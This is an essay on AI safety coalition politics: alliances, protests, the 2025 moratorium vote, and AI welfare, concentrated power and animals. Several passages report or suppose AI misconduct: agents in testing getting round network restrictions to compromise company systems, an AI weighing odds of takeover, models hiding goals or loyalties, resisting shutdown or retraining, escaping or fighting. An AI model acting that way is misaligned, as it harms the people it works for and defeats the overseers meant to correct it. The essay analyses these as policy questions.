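Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should usually disbelieve the claim that concern about one danger from AI distracts from another. Learning that a technology is frightening in one way seldom makes its other dangers seem smaller, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with extinction headlines mostly support his view. He also argues that measures against ordinary harms rarely get in the way of measures against extinction, since most things that help with one either help with the other or make no difference to it.

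How much AI safety has in common with other worries about AI depends on the policy. Parents, banks and safety researchers could all support a law that requires independent tests before a company releases a powerful model. A parent may want to know whether the model encourages self-harm, a bank may want to know whether it can break into computers, and a safety researcher may want to know whether it tries to escape human control. They might later argue about what the tests should cover. A pause in training more capable systems would appeal to the researcher and to people who fear for their jobs, but it would do little about deepfakes, because existing models can already make them.

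Mowshowitz allows some exceptions. Money spent on one problem isn't available for another, and some fixes that work on today's systems will fail on more capable ones. The most serious exception is when the remedies for two dangers conflict, as they do for concentrated power and loss of control. Spreading the technology widely guards against concentrated power but makes loss of control harder to prevent, and restricting it to a few supervised developers does the reverse. Mowshowitz thinks both problems need solving, and that people who notice only one tend to propose remedies that worsen the other.

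Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, makes the political case for allies. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape what it does. AI safety can't match the industry's money, so it needs constituencies with power of their own. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms" that will bring people to protests. He sees the underlying problem as a group of billionaire investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

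That diagnosis gives the allies a common opponent, but it leaves out part of what safety researchers fear. A publicly owned laboratory with admirable managers could also build a superintelligence that it couldn't control. If the allies won stronger public oversight of AI companies, some of them would think the job was done.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network after decades in television and video production, worries mainly about extinction but wants to approach the subject by "side roads". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Campaigners who talk only about superintelligence ignore what this family has already noticed.

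Neither man offers evidence that people who start with other worries about AI come to worry about extinction. The stronger case for alliances is that they can win votes, which doesn't always require allies to change their minds. A lawmaker's vote for testing counts the same whether the motive is protecting teenagers or preventing extinction.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

By contrast, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025 that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He says a movement can't recruit many people with complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so it would have to draw on existing feelings about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies.

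Leicht's objection about policy is that AI safety must keep changing its demands, which popular movements find hard. Supporters judge a movement by whether it gets what it asked for, and can see a change of demand as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, would have unworkable demands today. Leicht notes that Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united many kinds of Eurosceptic behind one policy, but that the UK Independence Party could not carry that support over to other issues.

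PauseAI avoids part of the problem by asking for the pause itself. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. The demand to stop until it is safe doesn't go out of date when training methods change, and supporters can leave the technical thresholds to the people who draft the treaty. A worldwide ban on superintelligence is surely more ambitious than leaving the European Union, though Leicht says that AI safety has no goal as ambitious as that. His objection remains strong against a movement for transparency rules or whistleblower protection, which are easier to pass but, as he says, unlikely to rally anybody.

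A movement for AI safety would also struggle to tell whether it was succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits without seeming to abandon their cause, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could even be setbacks. For example, if a company stopped releasing its most advanced models but kept using them internally, a group worried about children and chatbots might reasonably celebrate. This suggests that remedies for present harms conflict with remedies for existential risk more often than Mowshowitz's examples imply.

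Campaigners can still count treaty signatures, inspections or accidents. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that in July 2026, AI agents in internal testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Supporters can grasp an incident like that more easily than a probability. But a year with no reported accidents might only mean that companies had concealed them, so Leicht's objection still applies, though less strongly.

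He also fears capture, in which people who join a movement later replace its original aim with their own. Existential risk is less popular than anger at technology companies and harder to act on, so it could lose its place as the movement's focus to that anger. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, similarly told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm the alliance, and gave arguments over how much water data centres use as an example.

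Supporters of a broad movement reply that the public already ranks existential risk last among its concerns, and that the issue might not reach Congress at all unless it is raised alongside others. How well an alliance works depends on what the field could achieve alone. If allies drop the part on extinction from a joint bill, the field loses mostly time if no law on extinction would have passed otherwise, but it loses a law if it could have passed a narrow bill of its own. An organisation can also protect itself somewhat through its name. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, sees PauseAI's name as a safeguard because it states the main demand, which "AI safety" never did.

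### Support that looks bought, and allies who embarrass

Leicht's remaining objections are about how a movement would look to people in power. He worries about astroturfing, which means organising a campaign so that it looks spontaneous. If 5,000 people join a movement against AI, a lawmaker cares mainly because this suggests that many more voters agree. It is much weaker evidence of that if it turns out that a donor worried about extinction paid to recruit them. Leicht says that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes and dismiss much of the advice they can trace to its large funders. They could come to dismiss genuine public concern as well.

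Some defenders of movement-building answer that votes count the same whoever inspired them. That is true on election day, but lawmakers have to decide what to do before then, when they can only guess how many votes there are. A better reply is that lawmakers also have evidence that campaigners can't easily fake. In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Campaigners can also publish their donors from the start, which leaves opponents less to expose.

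Guilt by association is the objection with the most evidence behind it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired Sherman as director of public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it learned of the risk.

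Violence is a more serious problem. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack unreservedly, but news coverage still mentioned the group.

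In both cases, someone alarmed about extinction caused the embarrassment. The cases support Leicht's warning about movements, but they are poor evidence against working with people who have other worries. A teachers' union or a parents' group might well make AI safety look more ordinary.

Research on protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, but Leicht says this works only if outsiders can tell them apart. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactics, but her organisation credits the protests with drawing attention to home insulation and helping moderate groups win policy changes. AI groups have at least tried to separate. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that, according to PauseAI, the founders of Stop AI left because PauseAI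 wouldn't allow illegal protests. Few outsiders are likely to know this, and shared funding could make the groups look closer than they are.

Refusing to build a movement wouldn't prevent such incidents either. Someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone can become violent without joining anything, and Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. Leicht may be right that a movement would attract more attention to the worst of them.

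### Whether allies picture the same danger

In a LessWrong discussion before the London march of February 2026, one commenter argued that even well-behaved allies would create a problem. The commenter saw the field's main difficulty as getting people to understand that companies really are trying to build superintelligence, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Talking about present harms would make this harder, in the commenter's view, because it turns people's thoughts back to today's chatbots.

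The commenter would think differently if the field already had feasible, very helpful measures that only needed votes. But the measures that would help are radical, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight GPUs (the chips that run AI) or negotiating an international pause with China. Politicians will adopt them only if they have a fairly accurate picture of the danger.

Allies with other worries about AI are more useful for some demands than for others. A law on testing needs votes, and legislators can vote for it for any reason. A treaty restricting computing power worldwide would cost a great deal of money, and governments that had signed it to please voters who disliked chatbots would abandon it at the first difficulty. Not everyone in the coalition has to understand superintelligence, but the people who negotiate the treaty and vote on it do, and campaigners can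 explain it to them separately.

### Package nothing with the ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for stopping the development of superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people want them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, so that the message becomes simply "anti-AI". In *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the book's website, they decline because they want the coalition to include people who like AI art, drones and self-driving cars.

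They invite anyone who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, whatever else that person believes. They also encourage people who care about other problems with AI to work on them. But they ask these people to keep those causes separate from the effort to stop the race, so that nobody has to agree to a long list of other positions before joining.

Their model is Cold War cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered the other a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat, so they could set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation without settling their other disputes.

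The position handles the package deal problem well, because a conservative who wants the ban doesn't have to accept a union's view of automation. It also reduces the risk of capture, because new members can't change the demand without breaking the terms on which everyone joined. It differs from a conflationary alliance because the members agree on what they are asking for and disagree only about why.

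The weakness of this position is that it gives allies little in return. Each superpower had its own reason to avoid nuclear war, and neither had to convince the other of the danger. A union asked to support a ban on superintelligence may want help with layoffs first. If the safety group refuses, its coalition will be open to everyone but attract only people who already agree. The group could still offer the union something in return, such as lending it a lawyer, introducing it to a sympathetic senator or attending its rally as a guest, without adding the union's demands to its own.

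A ban on superintelligence won't seem neutral to everyone, even if it is proposed on its own. People who oppose regulation or distrust international agreements may consider it political. Leaving out other causes avoids unnecessary disputes, but people will still disagree about the ban.

### The vote on state AI laws

The largest alliance so far came together in 2025 to stop a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Republican senator Ted Cruz and others wanted to add a ten-year moratorium to President Trump's budget bill. Senate negotiations shortened it to five years, and it would have applied to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to CalMatters (2025).

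Opponents of the moratorium on state AI regulation included the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. More than 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose it, as MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, sent their own letter, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

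The tally exaggerates opposition to the moratorium. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, says Republican leaders knew by then that they had lost and arranged a unanimous vote to reunite the party, so the real margin was narrow. Thom Tillis, who had hardly been involved, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that "just hours earlier" it had looked as if the moratorium might survive (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

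Opponents of the moratorium needed Republican votes in the Senate. Minutes after the vote, an unrelated amendment failed 47 to 53 along party lines (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). If all 47 members of the Democratic side opposed the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to remove it, because a tie would have left it in the bill. One reporter counted three likely Republican opponents on the last night. By that count, they were one Republican senator short, and thousands of additional Democratic voters would not have changed that.

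The most important Republican was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that was supposed to leave states free to protect children and artists. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that she did so partly because she hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act. That night LawAI, a legal think tank with roots in effective altruism, published an analysis suggesting that the text might not protect such state laws. Advocacy groups sent it to the Senate leadership on Monday. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. She abandoned the compromise and proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium.

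Money also mattered. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes groups warning that states that regulated AI could lose access to $42 billion in broadband funding, not just the new $500 million. Trump had never said anything specific about the moratorium, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), so Republicans could oppose it without defying him.

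The groups that mattered most were therefore probably those that could reach Republican senators, namely the governors, populists such as Bannon, and advocates for children and artists. They are hard to rank because they all acted within a few days of each other and each has an interest in claiming credit. Blackburn described the result as a win for "children, creators, and conservatives" in the title of an article on her Senate website.

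AI safety played a smaller part, mostly through expertise and lobbying. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* notes that Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the New York Times. Leicht says PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Mowshowitz writes that almost nobody except the podcaster Joe Rogan mentioned extinction aloud, though Mowshowitz presumes the fear had some influence in the background.

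This is good evidence that people with other worries can win something the safety field wants. States kept the power to regulate dangerous AI systems because other people wanted to protect children and country singers. The opposition was influential partly because it looked genuine, which also supports Leicht's point about astroturfing.

The vote is much weaker evidence about how to pass a law. Opponents could each vote no for a different reason, and because winning left existing law as it was, they didn't have to agree on a definition, a regulator or a budget. Mowshowitz concludes that people opposing a bad bill can point out everything wrong with it, but people proposing a good one should emphasise the reasons that really matter. A commenter on his post thinks the naive lesson is the opposite, that campaigners should fill a bill with things other people want and build a giant coalition.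 The vote doesn't show which lesson is right, because nobody in it was trying to pass an AI law.

Later events suggest that blocking measures remained easier than getting them adopted. When the administration's allies tried to put the moratorium into a defence bill in November 2025, they were opposed by a coalition that included progressive Democrats, Bannon and the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas (UnHerd, 2025). In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asked the president to have powerful AI models tested and approved before release. Their request was close to what the safety field wants, though they had not adopted the field's other views. But technology billionaires persuaded Trump not to sign an executive order on AI that many in Washington had considered certain, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*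 (2026).

### The march through King's Cross

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns mainly on the harm AI already does. In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, which announced the march, Miller said he believed it would be the first coalition protest by AI activist groups. The marchers went from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta and Google. They asked the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in developing more advanced systems. According to PauseAI (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done so in principle.

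About 300 people were at the protest at its peak. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Those numbers are tiny for London, but PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people.

The organisers kept their groups distinct. Miller gave PauseAI a separate sign-up page and its own demands about future systems. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies should develop AI. In a citizens' assembly, a small group of ordinary people hear evidence on a subject and then recommend or decide policy. Pull the Plug's founders include Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. A third group, Assemble, campaigns for citizens' assemblies in general.

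These distinctions were less obvious at the march. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, but another speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Marchers told Transformer's reporter about data centres, water and stolen artwork. One participant, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, enjoyed the walk, but felt that most of the speeches seemed like generic left-wing complaints about big technology companies. One speaker objected to nuclear reactors powering new data centres.

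In the discussion afterwards, people talked about their concerns in small groups. Half the people at the same participant's table worried mainly about extinction. The final summary of all the tables mentioned extinction first in a long list of concerns. Another table reported that what everyone could agree on was wanting a way to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp. The participant might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group they disliked.

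A full-time PauseAI volunteer who was there disagreed, arguing that more people had come, that there had been little dilution, and that fear of losing power to AI seemed to lead naturally to fear of extinction. The volunteer also thought that activists from other movements knew a lot that newcomers from AI safety needed to learn.

We can't tell how many people the alliance added. PauseAI UK says the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 each at the peak. Another attendee guessed that there were three Pull the Plug supporters for every one from PauseAI. In that case, PauseAI would have brought about 75 people, and most of the growth since the previous summer would have come from Pull the Plug. Both estimates are uncertain because many people may have supported both groups.

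The march shows that two groups with different aims can share an event without merging or writing a joint programme, but not that the arrangement changed any company's behaviour or that the public understood what PauseAI wanted. Researchers could easily check public understanding at the next joint march by asking passers-by what they think the marchers are demanding. If most answer "less AI" or "tax the billionaires", a separate sign-up page was not enough to keep the two groups' messages distinct.

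### One movement, one demand or many groups

The simplest way to work with people who have other worries is to join them in one movement against harmful AI. It could be large and would have something to offer everybody in Sherman's Ohio family. But its members would have to agree on priorities, and one member's mistake would embarrass the rest. It could also become partisan. A reader who replied to McCoy and Sherman's arguments in Transformer warned against making AI safety part of a "broader lefty-activist omnicause", partly because a purely left-wing movement won't influence a right-wing administration.

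Members of a coalition built on one demand have to agree on less. In July 2026 about 350 people marched in San Francisco with an alliance that included Stop The AI Race, QuitGPT, PauseAI and Stop AI, according to *San Francisco*, an article on the far-left German site RF-News. PauseAI and Stop AI had split over illegal protest but could still join the same march. Many of the marchers were worried about jobs while local technology companies were laying people off.

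Protests later in the year focused more on superintelligence. Hundreds marched in London that autumn in a PauseAI UK demonstration, and the participants Yeni Şafak quotes talked about extinction and loss of control. One called cybersecurity important but separate. On 14 November, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco to demand a US-China treaty banning superintelligence. Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026) reports that the organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities.

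San Francisco's July protest, held by a wider alliance, drew twice as many people as the one in November, but the alliance may not be the reason. The November protest was one of several around the world, and the city's technology workers may have been angrier in July. London's autumn march also drew hundreds with a narrower focus. Attendance alone can't show which kind of coalition is better, particularly if politicians understand more clearly what the smaller crowd wants.

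Leicht prefers many separate groups, each with its own constituency. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by campaigning for laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Other groups could represent workers or artists. A narrow group is harder to capture because its members joined for a specific purpose, and its mistakes do less damage to AI safety if the public doesn't see it as a safety group.

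Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that an organisation that wants to work with unions may need to sound sceptical of technology and in favour of protecting jobs. That could disqualify it with security officials who want advice on preventing an AI disaster. Two organisations can divide this work between them, provided that outsiders believe they are separate. Some organisations could be openly Republican and others openly left-wing, and they should sometimes disagree in public.

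Organisations are better protected from each other's scandals if the public sees them as separate. Suppose five organisations each have an independent 10% chance of a scandal in a given year. Each has only that 10% chance of being hurt if it is judged separately, but if the public treats them as one movement, a scandal at any of them hurts all five, and the chance rises to 41%. Leicht thinks AI safety is too close to the second situation. Many groups fought for SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models, and the effort backfired. He says the damage reached most safety organisations.

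But Leicht's solution is open to his own objection about astroturfing. If a donor who fears extinction creates a group for artists or truck drivers, an opponent can call it a front and be partly right. Leicht warns against pretending, and suggests that groups with a real partisan or professional identity could raise money from people who care about that identity. Until they do, the groups will share a funder, and anyone who checks will see that they aren't independent.

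Narrow groups may also get what they want, such as a law against abusive images, without advancing the first cause. Leicht expects such groups to provide political support from one fight to the next, so somebody else would have to keep bringing up extinction.

A donor can also use the test for a second cause to judge whether a narrow group is a genuine ally. A real artists' organisation would keep defending artists if the danger of extinction disappeared. A group that would close instead is a safety campaign under another name, and a senator who relied on its members' support would have good reason to feel deceived.

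## AI welfare, animals and concentrated power

Artists had interests to defend long before AI, but other causes are urgent because of AI itself. AI systems may have welfare of their own, a few people may use AI to rule everyone else, and advanced AI will probably determine what happens to animals. People who work on these problems often deny that they have taken on a second cause. They are right if the work helps prevent a catastrophe. If it doesn't, they may still have a reason to start now, provided that the work can't wait until the danger has passed and does little harm to the field's credibility.

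### What safety work would do to a mind

Nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer or have interests. In their 2025 paper, *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims ask what safety work would mean morally if some systems can. They point out that many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or animals. The table pairs these questions with examples of the measures that raise them.

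| Safety measure | Question it raises if the system has interests |
|---|---|
| Keeping a system off the internet | Constraint |
| Testing it in invented situations that it takes for real | Deception |
| Reading its internal states | Surveillance |
| Retraining it to want something else | Alteration |
| Attacking it with hostile prompts to find weaknesses | Suffering |
| Deleting it | Death |
| Denying it any legal standing | Disenfranchisement |

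They judge the tension to be moderately strong. MINT Research's review *AI Welfare* considers identifying this tension the sharpest conceptual contribution of the recent literature. Some of the conflicts would be easy to resolve. For example, a developer can store a copy of a system instead of deleting it. Retraining is much harder to give up, because without it a developer would have few ways to correct a dangerous system.

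In *Understand, align, cooperate*, Long accepts that there are real tensions between AI safety and AI welfare but argues that many of the best measures would protect both humans and AI systems. If we can't tell what a system is thinking, we can't tell whether it is plotting against us or whether it is suffering. A system that doesn't want to do what we ask is dangerous, and its desires may also go unmet. A system that has no way to bargain with us may conclude that it has to hide, escape or fight. Long worries that people who look only for conflicts will miss the measures that help both sides.

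His argument about understanding is the strongest, since the same research on a model's internals could reveal deception or distress. His argument about alignment is weaker. A system that enjoys its work may be better off than one that resents it, but developers would have to train it to enjoy the work, and that is the alteration Long and his co-authors were worried about.

Cooperating with AI systems can make some of them less likely to attempt a takeover. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continuing to work for people at 40. It expects to gain from an attempt if it thinks the chance of success is above 40%. If its developers find out what it wants and can raise the value of working for them to 60 through small concessions, that threshold rises to 60%. A system that wants as much of the universe as it can get might value working for people at only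 1, and doubling that would hardly change its decision. Oscar Delaney makes this argument in *Is AI welfare work puntable*, saying that such concessions matter for systems near the boundary between rebelling and not.

Delaney adds that welfare itself probably doesn't matter here, because the system acts on its preferences whether or not it feels anything. Research into those preferences is therefore a safety measure, and a safety organisation could fund it even if it believed no machine would ever be conscious. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further, arguing on similar grounds that AI systems should be allowed to own property and make contracts, because a system with something to lose has less reason to rebel. Such an arrangement seems most likely to work while humans are still strong enough to enforce the contracts.

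People who care mainly about AI systems have their own reason to support safety work. Carl Shulman, quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, argues that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. An AI that had seized power might use other digital minds as ruthlessly as a human dictator would.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks concern for AI welfare makes the danger worse. In *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos puede ser catastrófico* (2026), a BBC article carried by El Mostrador, he says models could become even harder to control if their makers tell them to think they have feelings and rights. His main example is Anthropic, which trains its model Claude on a "constitution" that treats Claude's consciousness as an open question. He may be right about the effect, whether or not models are conscious. Researchers could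 test this by training one copy of a model on text that leaves the question open and another on text that denies any inner life, then comparing how often each resists shutdown.

### Whether AI welfare can wait

Delaney argues against waiting to work on AI welfare, but he first sets out the case for it. Consciousness is one of the hardest problems in philosophy, and today's AI systems are few compared with the digital minds that may exist later. Future AI systems far better than humans at philosophy and neuroscience could do the equivalent of millions of years of research in a few months or years. It would therefore make sense to prevent a takeover first, let those systems study welfare, and then act on what they find.

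His main objection is that the last two steps may never happen. An AI or a small group might seize control and keep its existing opinions about AI welfare. Or no single group might ever take charge, and different groups might send out space colonies with different values that nobody could later catch and correct. Even long, careful reflection might reach different conclusions depending on the opinions people started with.

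Delaney doesn't think this makes AI welfare as urgent as safety. He sets the value of a future with good reflection at 100 and guesses that a future without it might be worth 5. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one gains 0.95, while making the bad future 1% better gains at most 0.05, about a nineteenth as much. But he also says that colonising space without sound policies on AI welfare could do more harm than good. If the bad future is worth −50, the same shift in probability gains 1.5, and removing 1% of the harm gains up to 0.5, a third as much. How long AI welfare can wait therefore depends on whether one expects a future that neglects it to have little value or to do more harm than good.

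MINT Research notes that some American states have already moved to ban legal personhood for AI. A later legislature can repeal such a law, so this is weak evidence that early choices about AI will be permanent. Values may be harder to change than laws once developers have trained them into AI systems that help design their successors.

How much AI welfare work would set back AI safety depends on whether it takes money or people. Delaney estimates that funders spend perhaps 50 to 100 times less on AI welfare than on AI safety, so even doubling the AI welfare budget would take at most 2% of the safety budget. He thinks moving experienced staff would do more harm, because the field is shorter of talent than of money. However, newcomers could do much of the work. A Cambridge course on digital minds attracted more than 3,000 applications and admitted fewer than 100 people, and not all of the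 applicants would otherwise have worked on preventing extinction.

### Suleyman's objections and public opinion

Ordinary people find the idea of a conscious machine less absurd than a cautious campaigner might expect. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, around one in five Americans in 2023 thought that some existing AI was sentient. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave a 30% chance.

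More people in that survey supported welfare protections for such systems than opposed them, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. The question was also about systems that do have experiences, so a campaign for AI welfare would first have to persuade people that a particular product has them.

The public argument over AI welfare became much louder in autumn 2026. In September Suleyman published an essay attacking the idea that AI systems might be conscious. At the end of the month 404 Media reported on an "AI torture chamber", in which an anonymous programmer used a mathematical pattern associated with descriptions of pain to make chatbots write about extreme suffering. On 8 October Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. Singh (2026) reports in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* that the ban does not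 cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research.

This was a small measure, and Anthropic said it remained highly uncertain about Claude's moral status. But the measure drew Anthropic into an international argument about whether chatbots have feelings while the company was also warning of catastrophe. When Anthropic began its model welfare research in 2025, some critics had already complained that the research risked distracting from human concerns, including existential risk.

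Suleyman's objections have changed little. In an article printed in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), he called the principle behind model welfare "both premature and dangerous" and predicted that it would add "a new axis of division" to societies already arguing about identity and rights. On 1 November 2026 he wrote that he was surprised by how many people on X took AI rights seriously. People who reply to an executive on X are a poor sample of the public, but their replies suggest the idea attracts supporters as well as ridicule.

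He is not a neutral judge of the subject. *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"* criticises a paper he co-wrote for stating that its authors work for Microsoft without declaring it a conflict of interest. Companies like Microsoft would face large costs if the law made them consider the welfare of their products. Anthropic has commercial interests too, and some customers may prefer a chatbot that seems to have an inner life.

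None of this shows whether hearing a safety group talk about AI welfare makes people less worried about extinction. The experiments on political remarks suggest that the effect depends largely on whether AI welfare becomes associated with a political party. That could happen, since conservative Christian groups have been behind many of the state bills against AI personhood. A safety organisation that campaigned for AI rights might then lose conservatives who would otherwise support a ban on superintelligence.

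Suleyman's position offers a way to avoid that. According to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), he thinks developing conscious AI would be reckless, if it is possible. If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop AI development until they could design it out. People who want to protect AI systems and people who find the idea ridiculous could both support that demand. A pause would also give safety researchers more time, but Suleyman wants one only if consciousness appears, and there is no agreed test for that.

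### Control by a few people

Even supporters of AI welfare worry about who would benefit from AI rights. Jeff Sebo warns in *Is AI conscious?* (2026) that companies could use AI rights to gather political and economic power. If a company owns a million AI systems and each is allowed to hold property or speak in politics, the company has a million dependants whose goals it shaped through training.

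The wider argument about concentrated power doesn't depend on AI rights. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's jobs. A head of state or a company's chief executive might openly make AI systems loyal to one person. An insider might secretly build such loyalty into a system that governments and armies then adopt. A small group could also gain exclusive access to systems unusually good at cyberattacks, weapons design or strategy.

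If such a group could keep power forever, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so preventing it is part of AI safety's original cause. This work can't wait, because the danger arises as soon as AI can replace the people a coup needs. The argument doesn't depend on the LessWrong commenter's stronger claim that dictatorship was the most likely route to extinction.

The harder objection is that spreading AI widely, which guards against tyranny, also makes loss of control more likely, as Mowshowitz pointed out. Suppose each developer of superintelligence has an independent 5% chance of losing control of it, and the chance of somebody seizing power is 30% divided by the number of developers.

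| Developers | Someone loses control | Someone seizes power | At least one of these happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 34% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 23% |
| 5 | 23% | 6% | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 3% | 42% |

With these invented numbers, two or three developers are much safer than one or ten. If each developer's chance of losing control is 20% instead, a single developer is safest, though the combined risk is then 44%. So people who agree that both dangers are real can still disagree about whether to merge the leading projects or keep them apart, without either side having adopted a second cause.

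A similar conflict arises over how obedient AI systems should be. A system that always does what its developers tell it is easier to correct, but it would also help them carry out a coup. To refuse unlawful orders, it would need some judgement of its own, which people who fear loss of control are wary of giving it. One compromise is a system that declines to help with a seizure of power but never resists being switched off or retrained. The plotters could then retrain it to help them, so this works only if no single person can authorise the retraining.

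Other remedies serve both aims. Finding a loyalty that an insider has hidden in a model is much like finding a goal that the model itself has hidden, and outside inspectors could look for both. The field can support such inspections without deciding which danger is greater.

Credibility depends largely on how a campaigner describes the threat. Naming a particular president or billionaire as the likely dictator would be partisan and would probably lose half the audience. A rule against training a military AI to obey one person applies to every president. The L.A. Times also mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until guidelines are in place and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Someone who worries about both unsafe AI and concentrated power could support the pause and ask which courts or committees would supervise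 the department.

### Animals

Some animal advocates now think advanced AI will matter more to animals than any campaign. Factory farms hold more animals every year, and reforms that take twenty years may come too late to influence what happens after advanced AI arrives.

Suppose AI has a 70% chance of going well for humans and, if it does, a 70% chance of also going well for animals. If animals never do well when humans do badly, the chance that AI goes well for animals is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Raising either of the 70% chances to 80% would bring it to 56%. Someone who cares only about animals should therefore work on whichever chance is easier to raise, and that could well mean ordinary safety work. Advocates who reason like this want to join the AI safety field rather than compete with it. They could also contribute animal groups' years of practice in getting large companies to make concessions.

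*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, a LessWrong post for people who expect AI to transform the world, says the AI safety community already cares about animals. It says many members have done significant work for animals, and that the community has thought more about animals' long-term future than animal advocates have. It expects factory farming to disappear because growing meat doesn't require a brain that can suffer. The post is more concerned about wild animals, since people might fill other planets with rainforests without considering the animals that would live there.

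Some readers disagreed about how the AI safety community views animals. One cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is highly confident that animals have no moral status. Another said that safety researchers usually dismiss the subject by arguing briefly that an aligned AI will care about animals because some humans do. That commenter thinks the argument is probably correct but that the stakes are too high to rely on it. So many people in the field privately sympathize with animals, but apparently few work on the subject publicly.

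The post also argues that human concerns will matter more. Its guess is that a future with flourishing humans and almost no present-day animals would be at least 90% as good as one with both. A commenter asked what would happen if a superintelligence thought the same about humans. If a future without us seemed 90% as good to the AI and carried less risk of disaster, we would want it to have learned a different way of treating weaker creatures.

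This is close to the best argument for counting animals as part of AI safety. The post describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on 90 harmless statements about its life, such as having moved to Munich at 24 and owning a German Shepherd. The model began to act like Hitler. If models generalize this broadly from a few facts, a company that trained one to be indifferent to animals might also teach it something worse. Someone who doesn't care about animals could still want an experiment to test this.

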